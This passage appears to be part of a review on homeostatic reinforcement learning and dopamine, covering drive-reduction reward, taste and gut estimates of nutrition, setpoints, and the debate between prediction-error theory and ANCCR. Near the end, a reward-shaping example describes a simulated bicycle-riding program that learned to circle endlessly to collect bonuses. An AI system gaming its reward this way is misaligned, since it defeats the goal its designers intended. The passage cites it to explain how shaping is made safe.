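Defining reward as a fall in drive comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let Dₜ be the drive at step t, so that the reward for the first step is D₀ − D₁, the reward for the next is D₁ − D₂, and so on. The discounted sum of these rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Every drive after D₀ appears twice on the left. D₁, for example, is subtracted in the first reward and added in the next, where it is multiplied by γ, so its net contribution is −(1 − γ)D₁. Since the agent can't change its starting drive D₀, if γ is below 1, one plan earns more discounted reward than another exactly when its discounted sum of later drives is smaller. An agent that only pursues reward will therefore keep its body as close to the setpoints as it can.

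The published proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint. If a path ends elsewhere after w steps, its total discounted reward includes an extra term, −γʷD_w, so with a fixed deadline, the plan that earns the most reward may not have the smallest sum of drives. With no fixed deadline, the term shrinks to zero as w grows, provided the drives stay bounded.

Without discounting, the guarantee fails. If the drive equals the deficit, an animal whose deficit goes from 4 to 0 and stays there earns a total reward of 4 + 0 = 4. An animal whose deficit goes from 4 to 6 and then to 0 earns −2 + 6, which is also 4, because later recovery fully offsets the earlier harm. At γ = 0.9, the first animal still earns 4.0, but the second earns −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4. In the formula, γ = 1 makes the factor (1 − γ) zero, so what happens along the way no longer affects the total.

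Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future, but the argument depends on their choice of reward function. If reward were −D at every step, the two animals would earn 0 and −6 without any discounting, and the agent would prefer the safer path. So discounting is necessary for keeping the body stable when reward is the change in drive, but not when it is −D. Rewarding the change does give a thirsty agent a positive signal for each useful sip. Under −D, a sip that reduces the deficit from 4 to 3 would still bring a negative reward, though a smaller one than before.

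The proof concerns the best plan, and an animal could kill itself before it learns that plan. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint never strayed beyond 40 in a million trials, and agents that did not discount future rewards also stayed within bounds. Each action moved the state by a single unit and the agent could always undo it, so an agent that chose at random usually stepped back before it had gone far. The result is weak evidence that animals can learn safely when they can't undo a mistake, such as eating a poisonous mushroom.

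### Acting before a need arises

Hull's theory didn't easily explain why animals prepare for a need they don't yet have. In 1980 J. G. Mansfield and C. L. Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always preceded by a distinctive cue. On the first day the rats cooled markedly, but over eight days the effect disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The cue had evidently come to trigger a warming response that cancelled the drug's effect.

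When the cue appears, the rat's temperature is normal, so warming up takes it away from its setpoint. An RL agent can still learn to do this because it also counts later drives. Suppose ethanol will cool the rat by 2 degrees on the second step after the cue, and the rat can warm itself by 1 degree on the first. If it does nothing, its temperature is off by 0 degrees and then by 2. If it warms up, its temperature is off by 1 degree on both steps. If D is the squared deviation and γ is 0.9, the discounted sum of drives is 3.6 for doing nothing and 1.9 for warming up, so warming up earns more reward. If D were the plain deviation, the sums would be 1.8 and 1.9, and the rat would do better to wait. The explanation works in this example only because one large deviation counts for more than two small ones.

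Keramati and Gutkin simulated this kind of learning and predict that animals should be able to learn arbitrary preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. An older theory of predictive regulation treats such preparations as reflexes. RL also explains why animals will work for a light that signals food even though the light reduces no drive, which was another difficulty for Hull. In an RL model, the light gains value because it predicts a fall in drive.

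### Food by mouth and food by tube

If food is rewarding because it relieves a need, it should be just as rewarding when it bypasses the mouth. In 1952 Neal Miller and M. L. Kessen tested this on hungry rats. The rats learned when the reward was milk delivered straight into the stomach through a tube, but milk they drank was a stronger reward. Relief of hunger therefore seemed to be rewarding without any taste, though drinking added something. A defender of Hull could explain that difference by hunger too, since other experiments of the time found that drinking milk reduces hunger more promptly than receiving it by tube. Keramati and Gutkin cite Miller and Kessen for the claim that food by tube is sometimes not rewarding, although these rats did learn.

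Later experiments fit Hull's theory less well. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how Holman showed in 1968 that rats would press a bar for liquid food in the stomach only if they also felt something in the mouth or throat. Cold liquid through a tube in the nose worked because it chilled the throat. Warm liquid mostly failed, as did a tube that bypassed the throat, and the few rats that fed themselves this way were licking and gnawing the bar. When Holman used a retractable bar, which gave them little chance to lick it, they did not press for food. They did press if the food came with a taste of saccharin solution, even though the solution was too weak to make them press for it alone.

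David McFarland found a similar split between reward and satiety in 1969. McFarland trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, then disconnected that key and offered a yellow one. Birds that got water in the mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it, and pecked more slowly as their thirst eased. Birds that got the same water through a tube into the stomach never switched to it. Yet when McFarland divided the water between the two routes, the birds stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

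Keramati and Gutkin explain this by separating what a drink does from what the animal expects it to do. Taste supplies an estimate, K̂, of how far the drink will reduce the need, and the animal calculates reward from the estimate:

r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body changes by the true amount, K. Let D again be the squared deficit, and let the bird be 4 units short of water. A unit by mouth has K̂ = 1 and gives a reward of 7. A unit by tube has K̂ = 0 and gives no reward, though it reduces the deficit just as much. If half of each unit goes by each route, K̂ is 0.5 and the reward is 3.75, so the bird should work more slowly than for water by mouth alone but stop at the same total. The estimate also explains how dopamine cells can respond to unexpected food long before the animal has digested it.

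The weak point is assigning zero reward to food delivered by tube. Holman also gave rats one flavour before infusing eggnog into the stomach and another before infusing water, and the rats came to prefer the flavour paired with eggnog, by about 65 per cent to 35. In 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum found a far stronger preference, 96 per cent, in rats that had unlimited food and so no obvious deficit to repair. Mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a form of glucose they could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which they could use. Sclafani attributes this to a sensor in the gut wall that binds glucose but not fructose. For water, the 2025 review cites a 2022 experiment that separated a drink's effects in the mouth from its effects after absorption. Mice in that experiment learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

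The gut evidently supplies its own estimate, which a modeller can add to K̂. This keeps the equation but gives up part of Hull's idea, because the mice were learning from a chemical that usually accompanies energy, even when it supplied none. In more recent experiments that Sclafani describes, mice repeatedly licked a dry spout to receive fat through a tube, and took less when the fat was more concentrated, so their calories per hour stayed roughly constant. However, licking a spout still produces sensations in the mouth, and nobody had yet repeated the experiment with Holman's retractable bar.

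### An appetite for salt

The most detailed test of the taste estimate concerns sodium. Rats normally avoid very salty water, but drink it eagerly after a drug has depleted their sodium. They also drink lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt to them but supplies no sodium, and largely ignore potassium chloride, which tastes different. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, built a model with a single need, sodium, and let the agent correct its taste estimate after every drink:

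K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

Here ε is a learning rate. Sodium and lithium share one estimate because rats cannot tell them apart without experience. If the agent drinks equal amounts of both, the estimate moves towards the average of sodium's true value and zero, the value of lithium. In the simulations, it settled at about half the true value of a lick of sodium. A depleted agent drank the two salts about equally and soon gave up potassium, as rats do.

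The team then compared the model's prediction errors with dopamine recordings from other studies. In depleted rats, the first five of ten squirts of salt solution into the mouth had released more dopamine than the last five, and the model's errors fell in a similar way as its deficit shrank. The model also reproduced the finding that sodium and lithium released dopamine but potassium did not. These results are good evidence that dopamine responses depend on bodily need as well as on the outside event, but weaker evidence for this particular model. Duriez and colleagues built the confusion of lithium with sodium into the model, scaled both the dopamine and the errors to 1 before comparing them, and treated the lack of a significant difference as a match. With groups of only five or six, only large differences could reliably be detected.

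A more demanding test is whether an agent that has only lithium chloride to drink seeks it at first, then stops as its taste estimate falls towards zero, as it should under the learning rule. Nobody had run this experiment when Duriez and colleagues proposed it. It would need a control for sickness, because lithium chloride makes rats ill, which would probably also make them avoid it.

### Sweetness without calories, and eating when full

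Hull's critics also often cited saccharin, which tastes sweet and passes through the body unchanged, yet rats will run a maze or press a bar for it. Keramati and Gutkin treat this as an estimation error, since sweetness normally signals calories. If saccharin has an estimated effect of K̂ = 1 and an actual effect of K = 0, a sip at a deficit of 4 gives a reward of 7. The deficit stays at 4, so the next sip gives the same reward.

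How long the error should last depends on whether the animal corrects it. Under the sodium model's rule, with ε at 0.1, the estimate would fall to 0.12 after twenty sips, and saccharin would soon be almost worthless. Hull's critics, however, reported that hungry rats went on working for it. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that animals preferred and consumed more of a sweet solution without calories, but it was a much weaker reward than sugar and, unlike sugar, did not make them work harder over time. The data suggest an inherited liking for sweetness that experience can reduce but not abolish. If animals never corrected the inherited estimate, the solution should not have been a weaker reward than sugar, and if they corrected it completely, their preference should not have lasted. The reduction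 is less drastic than the complete loss of value in Dayan's simulation.

Experience with saccharin can also make the estimate for real sugar less accurate. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats sweet food that reliably contained extra calories and others sweet food that did not. The rats for which sweetness had stopped predicting calories ate more overall and gained more weight. This fits the idea that animals use taste to predict nutrition, and it shows that they can overeat when the prediction is bad. The proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable assumes that the estimate, K̂, is right on average.

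Eating when full is harder to explain as a mistake, because animals go on overeating rich food that really does contain calories. Keramati and Gutkin handle it by adding a bonus, T, for very palatable food:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

With D as the squared deviation and T = 6, an animal already at its setpoint gets a reward of 5 for the first extra unit of food, then 3, then 1, then −1, so it stops three units above the setpoint. In general, the bonus acts like raising the setpoint by T/(2K). This reproduces overeating, but nothing about bodily need determines how large T should be. The psychologist P. T. Young, one of Hull's rivals, held that animals seek foods "which they like rather than foods which they need" (quoted in *Ingestive Classics*, commentaries from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior), though he allowed that need could change what an animal likes. Adding a palatability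 bonus to a drive model means accepting much of Young's position.

### Balancing a diet over weeks

In the simulations so far, an agent picks from two or three actions. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, lets modellers give the agent a body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) simulates a four-legged animal with eight joints that has to walk to red and blue food balls, each supplying a different nutrient. The animal dies if either nutrient level strays too far from its setpoint. The network receives the state of the body, the distances to nearby food and the levels of the two nutrients. Its reward is the fall in the nutrient levels' squared distance from their setpoints, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort, added to help training. The animal learns both to walk and to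 choose food from this reward.

The team wanted to know whether such an agent would also compromise over its diet as real animals do. Nutritional biologists give animals a single unbalanced food and measure how much they eat in the long run. Suppose an animal would ideally eat 10 units of each nutrient, and its only food contains twice as much red as blue. Biologists have described three patterns:

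- Under "closest distance", the animal gets as near to the ideal point as the food allows, with 12 red and 6 blue.
- Under "equal distance", its excess of one nutrient equals its shortage of the other, with 13.3 red and 6.7 blue.
- Under "no interaction", it regulates only one nutrient. If that is blue, it eats 20 red and 10 blue.

Yoshida and colleagues produced all three patterns with the same reward function by changing only the simulated metabolism. A body that uses up each nutrient separately gave the closest-distance pattern, one that converts a surplus of either nutrient into the other gave equal distance, and one that discards surplus red gave no interaction. They then kept the first metabolism and varied the need weights, counting blue up to 16 times as heavily as red. As the ratio rose, the agent's pattern shifted from closest distance towards no interaction.

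A modeller who sees an animal ignore one nutrient therefore can't tell from its intake whether its body discards the surplus or its reward function gives that nutrient little weight, and would have to measure its metabolism to find out. The agreement with real animals is also weaker than it looks, because the nutrients are imaginary, the setpoints are zero by definition, and the averages include only agents that survived the test. The simulation does show that a reward based on two bodily variables can produce complete foraging behaviour without separate rewards for walking or reaching food.

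### Counting energy instead of deficits

A newer theory also starts from the body but has no drive function. In 2026, Cohen and Atzil's *A metabolic framework for reward* proposed that animals learn whatever reduces the energy they use to run their bodies. When something disturbs the body, such as a rise in blood glucose after a meal, the "Metabolic Effort" is the area between the baseline and the curve of the body's response over time. If the animal later learns to handle the same disturbance with less effort, perhaps by chewing more or by releasing insulin before it eats, the reduction in area is the "Metabolic Gain", which takes the place of reward. For example, a response of 4 units that lasts five steps has an area of 20. If learning cuts it to 2 units for four steps, the area is 8 and the gain is 12.

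Cohen and Atzil list three differences from standard RL. The brain models the inside of the body instead of outside rewards, effort replaces the reward prediction error as the main signal for adjustment, and animals learn bodily responses as well as behaviour. They also give dopamine and opioids new roles. Dopamine turns bodily processes up, opioids turn them down, and the resulting changes in energy use produce motivation and relief.

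The theory is closer to the homeostatic model than these differences suggest. If drive is the deviation from baseline, the area under the curve is the undiscounted sum of drives, and the gain is how much learning reduces that sum. Keramati and Gutkin's agent already minimises a discounted version of the sum, and in the ethanol simulation the agent learned a bodily response. The main advantage of the new theory is that researchers can measure the curves directly. But an area under a glucose curve is not an amount of energy, and comparing it with a change in temperature or heart rate requires a conversion that the theory doesn't include. The theory also lacks a rule for deciding which of the animal's actions deserves credit for a gain. Cohen and Atzil acknowledge findings that go against the roles they assign to the two chemicals, including evidence that opioids can increase eating and sexual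 behaviour and that dopamine can suppress immune responses. They suggest that one process may set off the other in such cases, but if either chemical can be followed by the other, the theory becomes difficult to test.

### Where the setpoints come from

Every reward in the homeostatic model depends on the setpoint, H*, which modellers have rarely measured. Temperature is the easiest case, since a thermometer shows the level that a healthy animal maintains. In the nutrition simulation, the team chose setpoints of zero. Duriez and colleagues inferred the sodium setpoint from behaviour, along with five other quantities: the learning rate, the randomness of choice, the effect of a drink, the rate of sodium loss and the penalty for drinking. They fitted all six to a single number, the rats' preference score of 0.1 for potassium over sodium, so many other combinations would have fitted as well.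 The fit gave a range of plausible setpoints, including 212, in arbitrary units that can't be compared with the sodium in a rat's blood.

The shape of the drive is no better known. Morville, Friston and colleagues complained of "unprincipled drive functions" in *The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (2018), and Duriez and colleagues themselves call measuring the drive from behaviour a key challenge. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the drive could be −ln p(H), apart from a constant, where p(H) is the probability of finding an animal of that species in state H. Rare states would then have high drives. If body temperature followed a bell curve, for example, the drive would grow with the square of the deviation from the mean, with no free exponents. But animals are rarely found in dangerous states partly because they act to avoid them, so the probabilities already include the behaviour that the drive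 should explain. Two of the critics, Morville and Hulme, later joined Gutkin in arguing that the drive's properties are compatible with curves of survival probability. These curves avoid this circularity if researchers set the animals' states themselves and then measure survival, but they may have sharp thresholds that a smooth drive misses.

The body may also have no stored target. Some physiologists think that weight merely settles where the processes that raise and lower it balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that a drive function whose lowest point is the settling level can describe such a system. That is enough for a model that only summarises behaviour, but someone who claims that the brain computes reward from a setpoint needs evidence that the brain represents one. The 2025 review is strongest here, because it cites experiments that trace signals about hunger and thirst to dopamine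 cells. It is more speculative when it extends setpoints to company or wealth, where no blood test can measure the deficit. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin described rewards without a bodily regulator, such as novelty and company, as a challenge for the future.

Modellers cannot reliably read the setpoint from the point at which an animal stops eating or drinking. A full stomach can stop a thirsty rat before it has replaced the water it lacks, and palatable food can keep an animal eating past its setpoint. Changing the food's concentration can help distinguish the effect of palatability from a higher setpoint. In the model, a palatability bonus of 6 per mouthful raises the stopping level by 3 if each mouthful contains one unit of nutrient, but only by 1.5 if it contains two. A true rise in the setpoint would raise the stopping level by the same amount at both concentrations, but so would a constant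 error in the animal's sense of its own hunger. To separate those two, a researcher would have to record the signals that carry information about the body's state to the brain.

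## Deciding how reward reaches the learner

Once a rule has computed a reward, that number has to reach the part of the animal that learns. A standard RL program receives it through a dedicated channel, separate from the senses, and does not need to interpret it. Biologists disagree about whether animals have a similar channel, partly because they conflate three different signals.

### The drink, the reward and the error

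Suppose a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice. The sensory event is cold, sweet liquid on the tongue, which ordinary taste and touch nerves detect. The reward is the number, say 1, that the brain computes from this sensation and the monkey's thirst. If the monkey expected a reward of 0.8, the prediction error is 0.2.

The learner needs only the prediction error, δ, because the rule that updates values, V ← V + αδ, has no separate term for reward. A brain could therefore have a dedicated pathway for prediction errors without having a dedicated pathway or sense organ for reward.

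An error line would also be a poor reward detector. An error of 0.2 could mean a reward of 1 when the monkey expected 0.8, or a reward of 0.2 when it expected nothing. Dopamine neurons respond less to juice that the monkey expects, and they receive signals about needs such as hunger from the hypothalamus, a region that monitors the body. Much of the evaluation has evidently happened by the time they fire, although Juechems and Summerfield note that some RL researchers call them the "reward retina", as if they sensed reward directly.

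### Replacing reward with stimulation

The oldest evidence for a reward channel comes from electrical stimulation of the brain. James Olds put a rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to send a quarter-second of current into its brain. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) established that such stimulation could reinforce behaviour. This was awkward for Hull's drive-reduction theory because, as Olds later pointed out, animals work to turn on brain stimulation as well as to turn off discomfort.

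Animals will learn to stimulate their own brains electrically without getting food, drink or relief from any obvious need, but this does not show which signal the current imitates. The current might produce a pleasant sensation that the brain then evaluates, or it might act as a reward or a prediction error. Behaviour can hardly distinguish the last two, because reward is one of the terms added together to get the prediction error.

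Current that adds 1 to the prediction error has the same effect as a reward of 1. The two differ only if the current holds the error at 1 whatever the rat expects. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of pressing the lever would then rise by 0.1 on every press without limit, whereas an ordinary reward of 1 would raise it to at most 1.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain supply the prediction error. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) recounts that when animals received juice, the firing of these cells reflected the difference between expected and actual value. The cells respond strongly to unexpected rewards and less to expected ones. They also respond to cues that predict reward, and their firing falls below its usual rate when an expected reward does not arrive. Prediction errors follow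 the same pattern, but recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes the learning.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with light. They modified dopamine neurons in mice so that the light would activate the cells' fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine. For each mouse, they calibrated the light against the response to an 8-microlitre drop of water. One odour was followed by the light on 75 per cent of trials, and another odour was followed by nothing.

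Over days of training, dopamine in the five mice began to rise at the first odour and dip when the expected light did not come. It also rose less when the light was expected than when it was unexpected, which suggests that the light acted like a reward and did not hold the error at a fixed level.

The stimulation was far from a complete substitute for water, though. The response to the odour was only about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues estimated elsewhere in the study that this circuit discounts future reward by a factor of about 0.53 per second. Because the light came 1.5 seconds after the odour began, a perfect substitute should have produced an odour response of roughly 0.75 × 0.53^1.5, or 29 per cent of the response to unexpected water. They suggest that the stimulation may have been too local, or that it lacked something that normally accompanies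 natural reward.

They also traced how the circuit calculates the error. D1 neurons in the accumbens, named for their type of dopamine receptor, responded increasingly to the odour during training but did not respond to the dopamine itself, as expected if they store value. The team then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. If the neurons' activity represents value and jumps from 0 to 1, stays there and drops back to 0, the prediction-error formula with no reward and γ = 0.9 gives 0.9 at the start, −0.1 while the activity lasts and −1 at the end. The dopamine neurons responded with this pattern, including the slight dip in the middle, which would be absent if they tracked only the rate of change in value.

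With real water, silencing this part of the accumbens greatly increased the dopamine response to expected drops but not to unexpected ones. Without the stored expectation, less was subtracted from the response to each expected drop.

*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reported these experiments in June, along with outside comments. Kauê Costa, a psychologist, said the case would be stronger if the stimulation were shown to change what animals choose, since the team had measured only facial movements. Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) partly filled that gap by showing that mice continuously adapted their choices to earn stimulation of dopamine neurons. Pan found that stimulation at the time of reward could start and maintain reward seeking, but that stimulation in place of a cue could not start it. Dopamine therefore seems to be more effective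 at producing learning than at prompting an animal's next action.

These experiments support a dedicated line for the error, but they cannot show whether reward has one too, because the light acts after the point at which the brain would have evaluated the water. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

### Signals from the mouth and the gut

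Signals about food reach the dopamine system by at least two routes. Signals from the mouth arrive within moments, while those from the gut take longer and travel largely through the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain. Dayan reviews experiments that separate the two routes by delivering another substance straight to the stomach each time the animal licks.

In one of these experiments, sugar and the calorie-free sweetener sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, but the release in the dorsal striatum depended on nutritional value. Researchers disagree about how the nutritional signal reaches the striatum. One group traced it through the right vagus nerve to the dorsal striatum, while another traced much of it through the left vagus nerve to dopamine neurons that mainly supply the ventral striatum.

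The gut route looks like a good candidate for a reward channel because it is separate from taste and smell and leads to dopamine neurons. But a signal that nutrients have arrived does not identify the food that supplied them. Dayan cites evidence that animals confuse nutritious and non-nutritious pellets if they receive them less than two minutes apart. The signal also doesn't determine how much the nutrients are worth, which depends on what the animal lacks.

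Sometimes no sense organ could supply the evaluation. In zebra finches, for example, dopamine neurons signaled an error in response to a distorted syllable only while the bird was singing.

### Whether dopamine attaches value to cues

The dopamine signal usually modelled as reward prediction error may carry more than errors about reward. In mice, Kutlu (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli triggered dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, and that the response faded as the animals got used to them. Raising or lowering dopamine during this period changed how well the mice later learned about the same stimuli. A modeller could treat novelty as a small reward, but Kutlu concluded that these effects could not be predicted from associations alone.

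*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* raises a more serious problem. In three experiments, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which. If dopamine attaches value to whatever came before it, the earlier cues should have gained value. The cues did not gain value, but the rats learned to connect them with the later events.

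Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* by putting the cue after the reward. Animals normally learn from this order both that the cue goes with that particular reward and that it signals the reward's absence. Inhibiting dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue abolished both kinds of learning. Seitz and colleagues call dopamine a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

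If dopamine attaches value to a cue, the cue stays attractive until new experience changes that value. If dopamine only helps the animal learn that one event follows another, the animal has to evaluate the expected event when it chooses, so its current hunger or thirst can affect that evaluation immediately. A model of the second kind therefore has to compute reward both when the animal chooses and when food arrives.

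The D1 neurons' growing response to the odour in Campbell and colleagues' experiment does not settle the question, because it could represent the odour's value or merely the knowledge that stimulation is coming.

### Learning by looking back from the reward

Researchers also dispute whether dopamine signals prediction errors at all. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals wait for something meaningful to happen and then search their memory for its cause. The model is called ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

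The model stores how often a cue came before a reward, compared with how often it would have done so by chance. Suppose a tone leads to food only 10 per cent of the time, but all food follows a tone. Looking forward, the chance of food after a tone is 0.1. Looking back, the chance that a tone came before the food is 1. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(food | tone) = P(tone | food) × P(food) / P(tone)

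Food is a tenth as frequent as the tone, so the forward prediction is 1 × 0.1. If the food stops, its frequency and the forward prediction both drop to zero. But the backward association doesn't change, because the animal updates it only when food arrives.

Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine in the accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar solution at unpredictable times, 12 seconds apart on average. An error-based model predicts the largest response to the first drops, because the mice expect those least. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow with repeated drops, and it did in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar was good.

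In another test, mice learned that sugar followed a tone after 3 seconds, and the team extended the delay to 9 seconds. At a discount factor of 0.9 per second, one of the published estimates for mice, the dopamine response to the tone should have fallen by nearly half. The mice learned the new delay, but the response did not change significantly.

Jeong and colleagues concede that some error-based model might still fit their data, because modellers can choose which states the animal distinguishes. Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group, treats this freedom as a weakness in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, arguing that a theory cannot be proved wrong if its supporters count every version that works as a success and blame every failure on the choice of states.

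Namboodiri's example is dopamine that ramps up steadily as a trained animal nears a reward. In the original theory, a large error near the end of a trial should raise the value of the moments before it. The error should then shrink on later trials until the ramp disappears. Modified versions can produce a stable ramp, but by a different mechanism.

### The reply from prediction-error theory

Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory ran the light experiments, replied in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* by citing a test that depends less on the choice of states. Uchida's group had put mice in a virtual corridor and suddenly moved them closer to the reward or further from it. Dopamine briefly rose when the mice were moved closer and fell when they were moved away, as expected if it follows changes in value. Uchida reports that ANCCR did not reproduce this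 pattern in simulations.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used extra rewards to compare the theories. Thirsty mice first learned that odour A led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, on trials that had been blank. Another group received the same extra water, but after a new odour, C. In both groups odour A now came before half of the rewards, so a simple backward-looking model predicts that both would lose interest in it equally.

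Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. In the group for which odour C signalled the extra water, licking after odour A did not decrease and the dopamine response fell much less.

An error-based model can explain this because the response to an odour depends on how much value rises when the odour appears. Suppose odour A is worth 0.7 and waiting for the next trial is worth 0.1, so the odour raises value by 0.6. If unannounced water makes waiting worth 0.4, the rise shrinks to 0.3, even though odour A predicts water as well as before. Waiting is worth less when the extra water is announced than when it is unannounced, because there is always a delay between odour C and the drink.

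The explanation works only if the model has suitable states. A model with no states between trials predicts no change in either group, and one that perfectly times the whole interval predicts a similar fall in both. Qian and colleagues' best model assumes that the mouse is unsure whether the next trial is near and becomes more confident that it is as time passes. The mice's licking provides some independent evidence for this. After an odour that signalled no water, mice in the unannounced group stopped licking and gradually started again. The team also trained small neural networks on only the sequence of odours and rewards, and the networks developed similar internal states without having them built in.

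### The debate in 2026

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that mice may treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly interchangeable. If so, announced water would still support the general idea that an odour comes before water, which would protect odour A. The explanation is plausible, but it adds a process that the original ANCCR model lacked.

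Their new experiment is a stronger argument. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. For one group, tone A then sounded repeatedly without sugar. The other group also heard tone A without sugar, but on other trials tone B still led to sugar. After a further phase in which neither tone brought sugar, the team restored the original rule. The first group responded to tone A again within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of its mice never responded to tone A again.

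ANCCR explains this odd result. Each reward that follows tone B comes without tone A before it, which weakens the backward association with A. When the team suppressed dopamine during those rewards, the memory of tone A survived. The memory faded even when the rewarded B trials came in separate sessions, days after the mice had stopped responding to A. That counts against the alternative explanation that the animal decides whether to keep the old memory while it is learning to ignore the tone.

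In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), mice that heard a tone followed by sugar about once a minute needed 94 pairings on average to learn the connection, while mice that received a pairing every ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned after roughly an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone also developed about ten times faster per pairing in the second group.

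A modeller can reproduce this by giving the second group a learning rate ten times higher, but standard RL doesn't explain why the rates should differ. ANCCR does, because in that theory the amount learned from each reward depends on the time since the last one. Whichever theory is right, modellers should not apply a learning rate fitted at one spacing to another.

*Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) argues that the original theory is probably too simple, but that a more general idea of prediction error can explain ramps, responses to sensations and movements, and dopamine's influence on action. It accepts that some findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation. In 2026 Daw told Mesa that the light experiments strengthened the error theory, while Namboodiri said they did not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also compares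 the present moment with the one before.

There is now strong evidence that part of the dopamine system can compute a difference between successive values. But the spacing and erasure experiments strongly suggest that the textbook learning rule doesn't describe everything dopamine does. Neither the error theory nor ANCCR explains where reward comes from. The error theory takes reward as an input, and ANCCR assumes that some events are innately meaningful, so a modeller mainly interested in why an animal wants water can leave the dispute between them open.

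### Wanting and liking

So far reward has been a single number, however it reaches the learner. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues argue that it has at least two parts. "Liking" is the pleasure-related response to a food, which researchers measure in animals through particular movements of the face and mouth. "Wanting" is the pull that makes an animal approach the food and work for it. Berridge puts both terms in quotation marks because neither means quite what it does in ordinary speech.

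Opioids alter "liking", while changes in dopamine affect "wanting" and leave "liking" largely unchanged. People with an addiction can strongly "want" a drug that they no longer much "like". A model with one reward number can't represent this, because it has to make the drug either attractive or unattractive.

In Berridge's theory of incentive salience, bodily need raises or lowers how much an animal "wants" a reward. Suppose an animal has learned that sugar is worth 2. Hunger might multiply this by 1.5, making the "wanting" 3, while a full stomach might multiply it by 0.5, making it 1. This change requires no new learning, which fits the finding that animals approach food faster or more slowly as soon as their hunger changes.

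Need also seems to affect what animals learn. Animals that ate a food while hungry later prefer it to other foods even when full, so a modeller may have to include hunger both in how the animal updates values and in how it acts on them. Juechems and Summerfield object that the theory doesn't specify how the brain represents need, or how an animal chooses which appetite to satisfy.

### Liking as an early estimate

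Dayan's view that sweetness is an early estimate of nutrition also explains why an animal might have both systems. "Liking" provides the estimate immediately, and a later signal from the gut can cancel it.

The idea comes from reward shaping, in which an engineer adds rewards to help a program learn. Careless shaping can backfire. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a program bonuses for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles. If moving closer earns 1 point and moving away carries no penalty, the program gains another point with every lap.

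Andrew Ng and colleagues found a way to prevent this in 1999. The engineer gives each state s a number, φ(s), called its potential, and rewards only changes in potential. Without discounting, the error becomes

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + [φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)] + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Moving closer to the goal now gives a reward of 1 and moving away gives a reward of −1, so the rewards over a full lap sum to zero. The bonuses speed up learning without changing which plan is best.

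In Dayan's account, a sweet taste raises the potential, which returns to zero when the signal from the gut arrives. The table shows this for the three foods in Dayan's simulation, before the animal has learned anything about them.

| Food | Potential from taste | Nutritional reward | Signal on tasting | Signal on digestion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nourishing but not sweet | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
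| Very sweet, no nutrients | 2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nourishing | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The total always equals the nutritional reward, so in the long run the animal values food correctly. Shaping speeds up the learning. If digestion comes ten steps after tasting, a simple learner without shaping passes the value back one step per meal. With shaping and an accurate taste estimate, the first bite already produces the correct prediction error.

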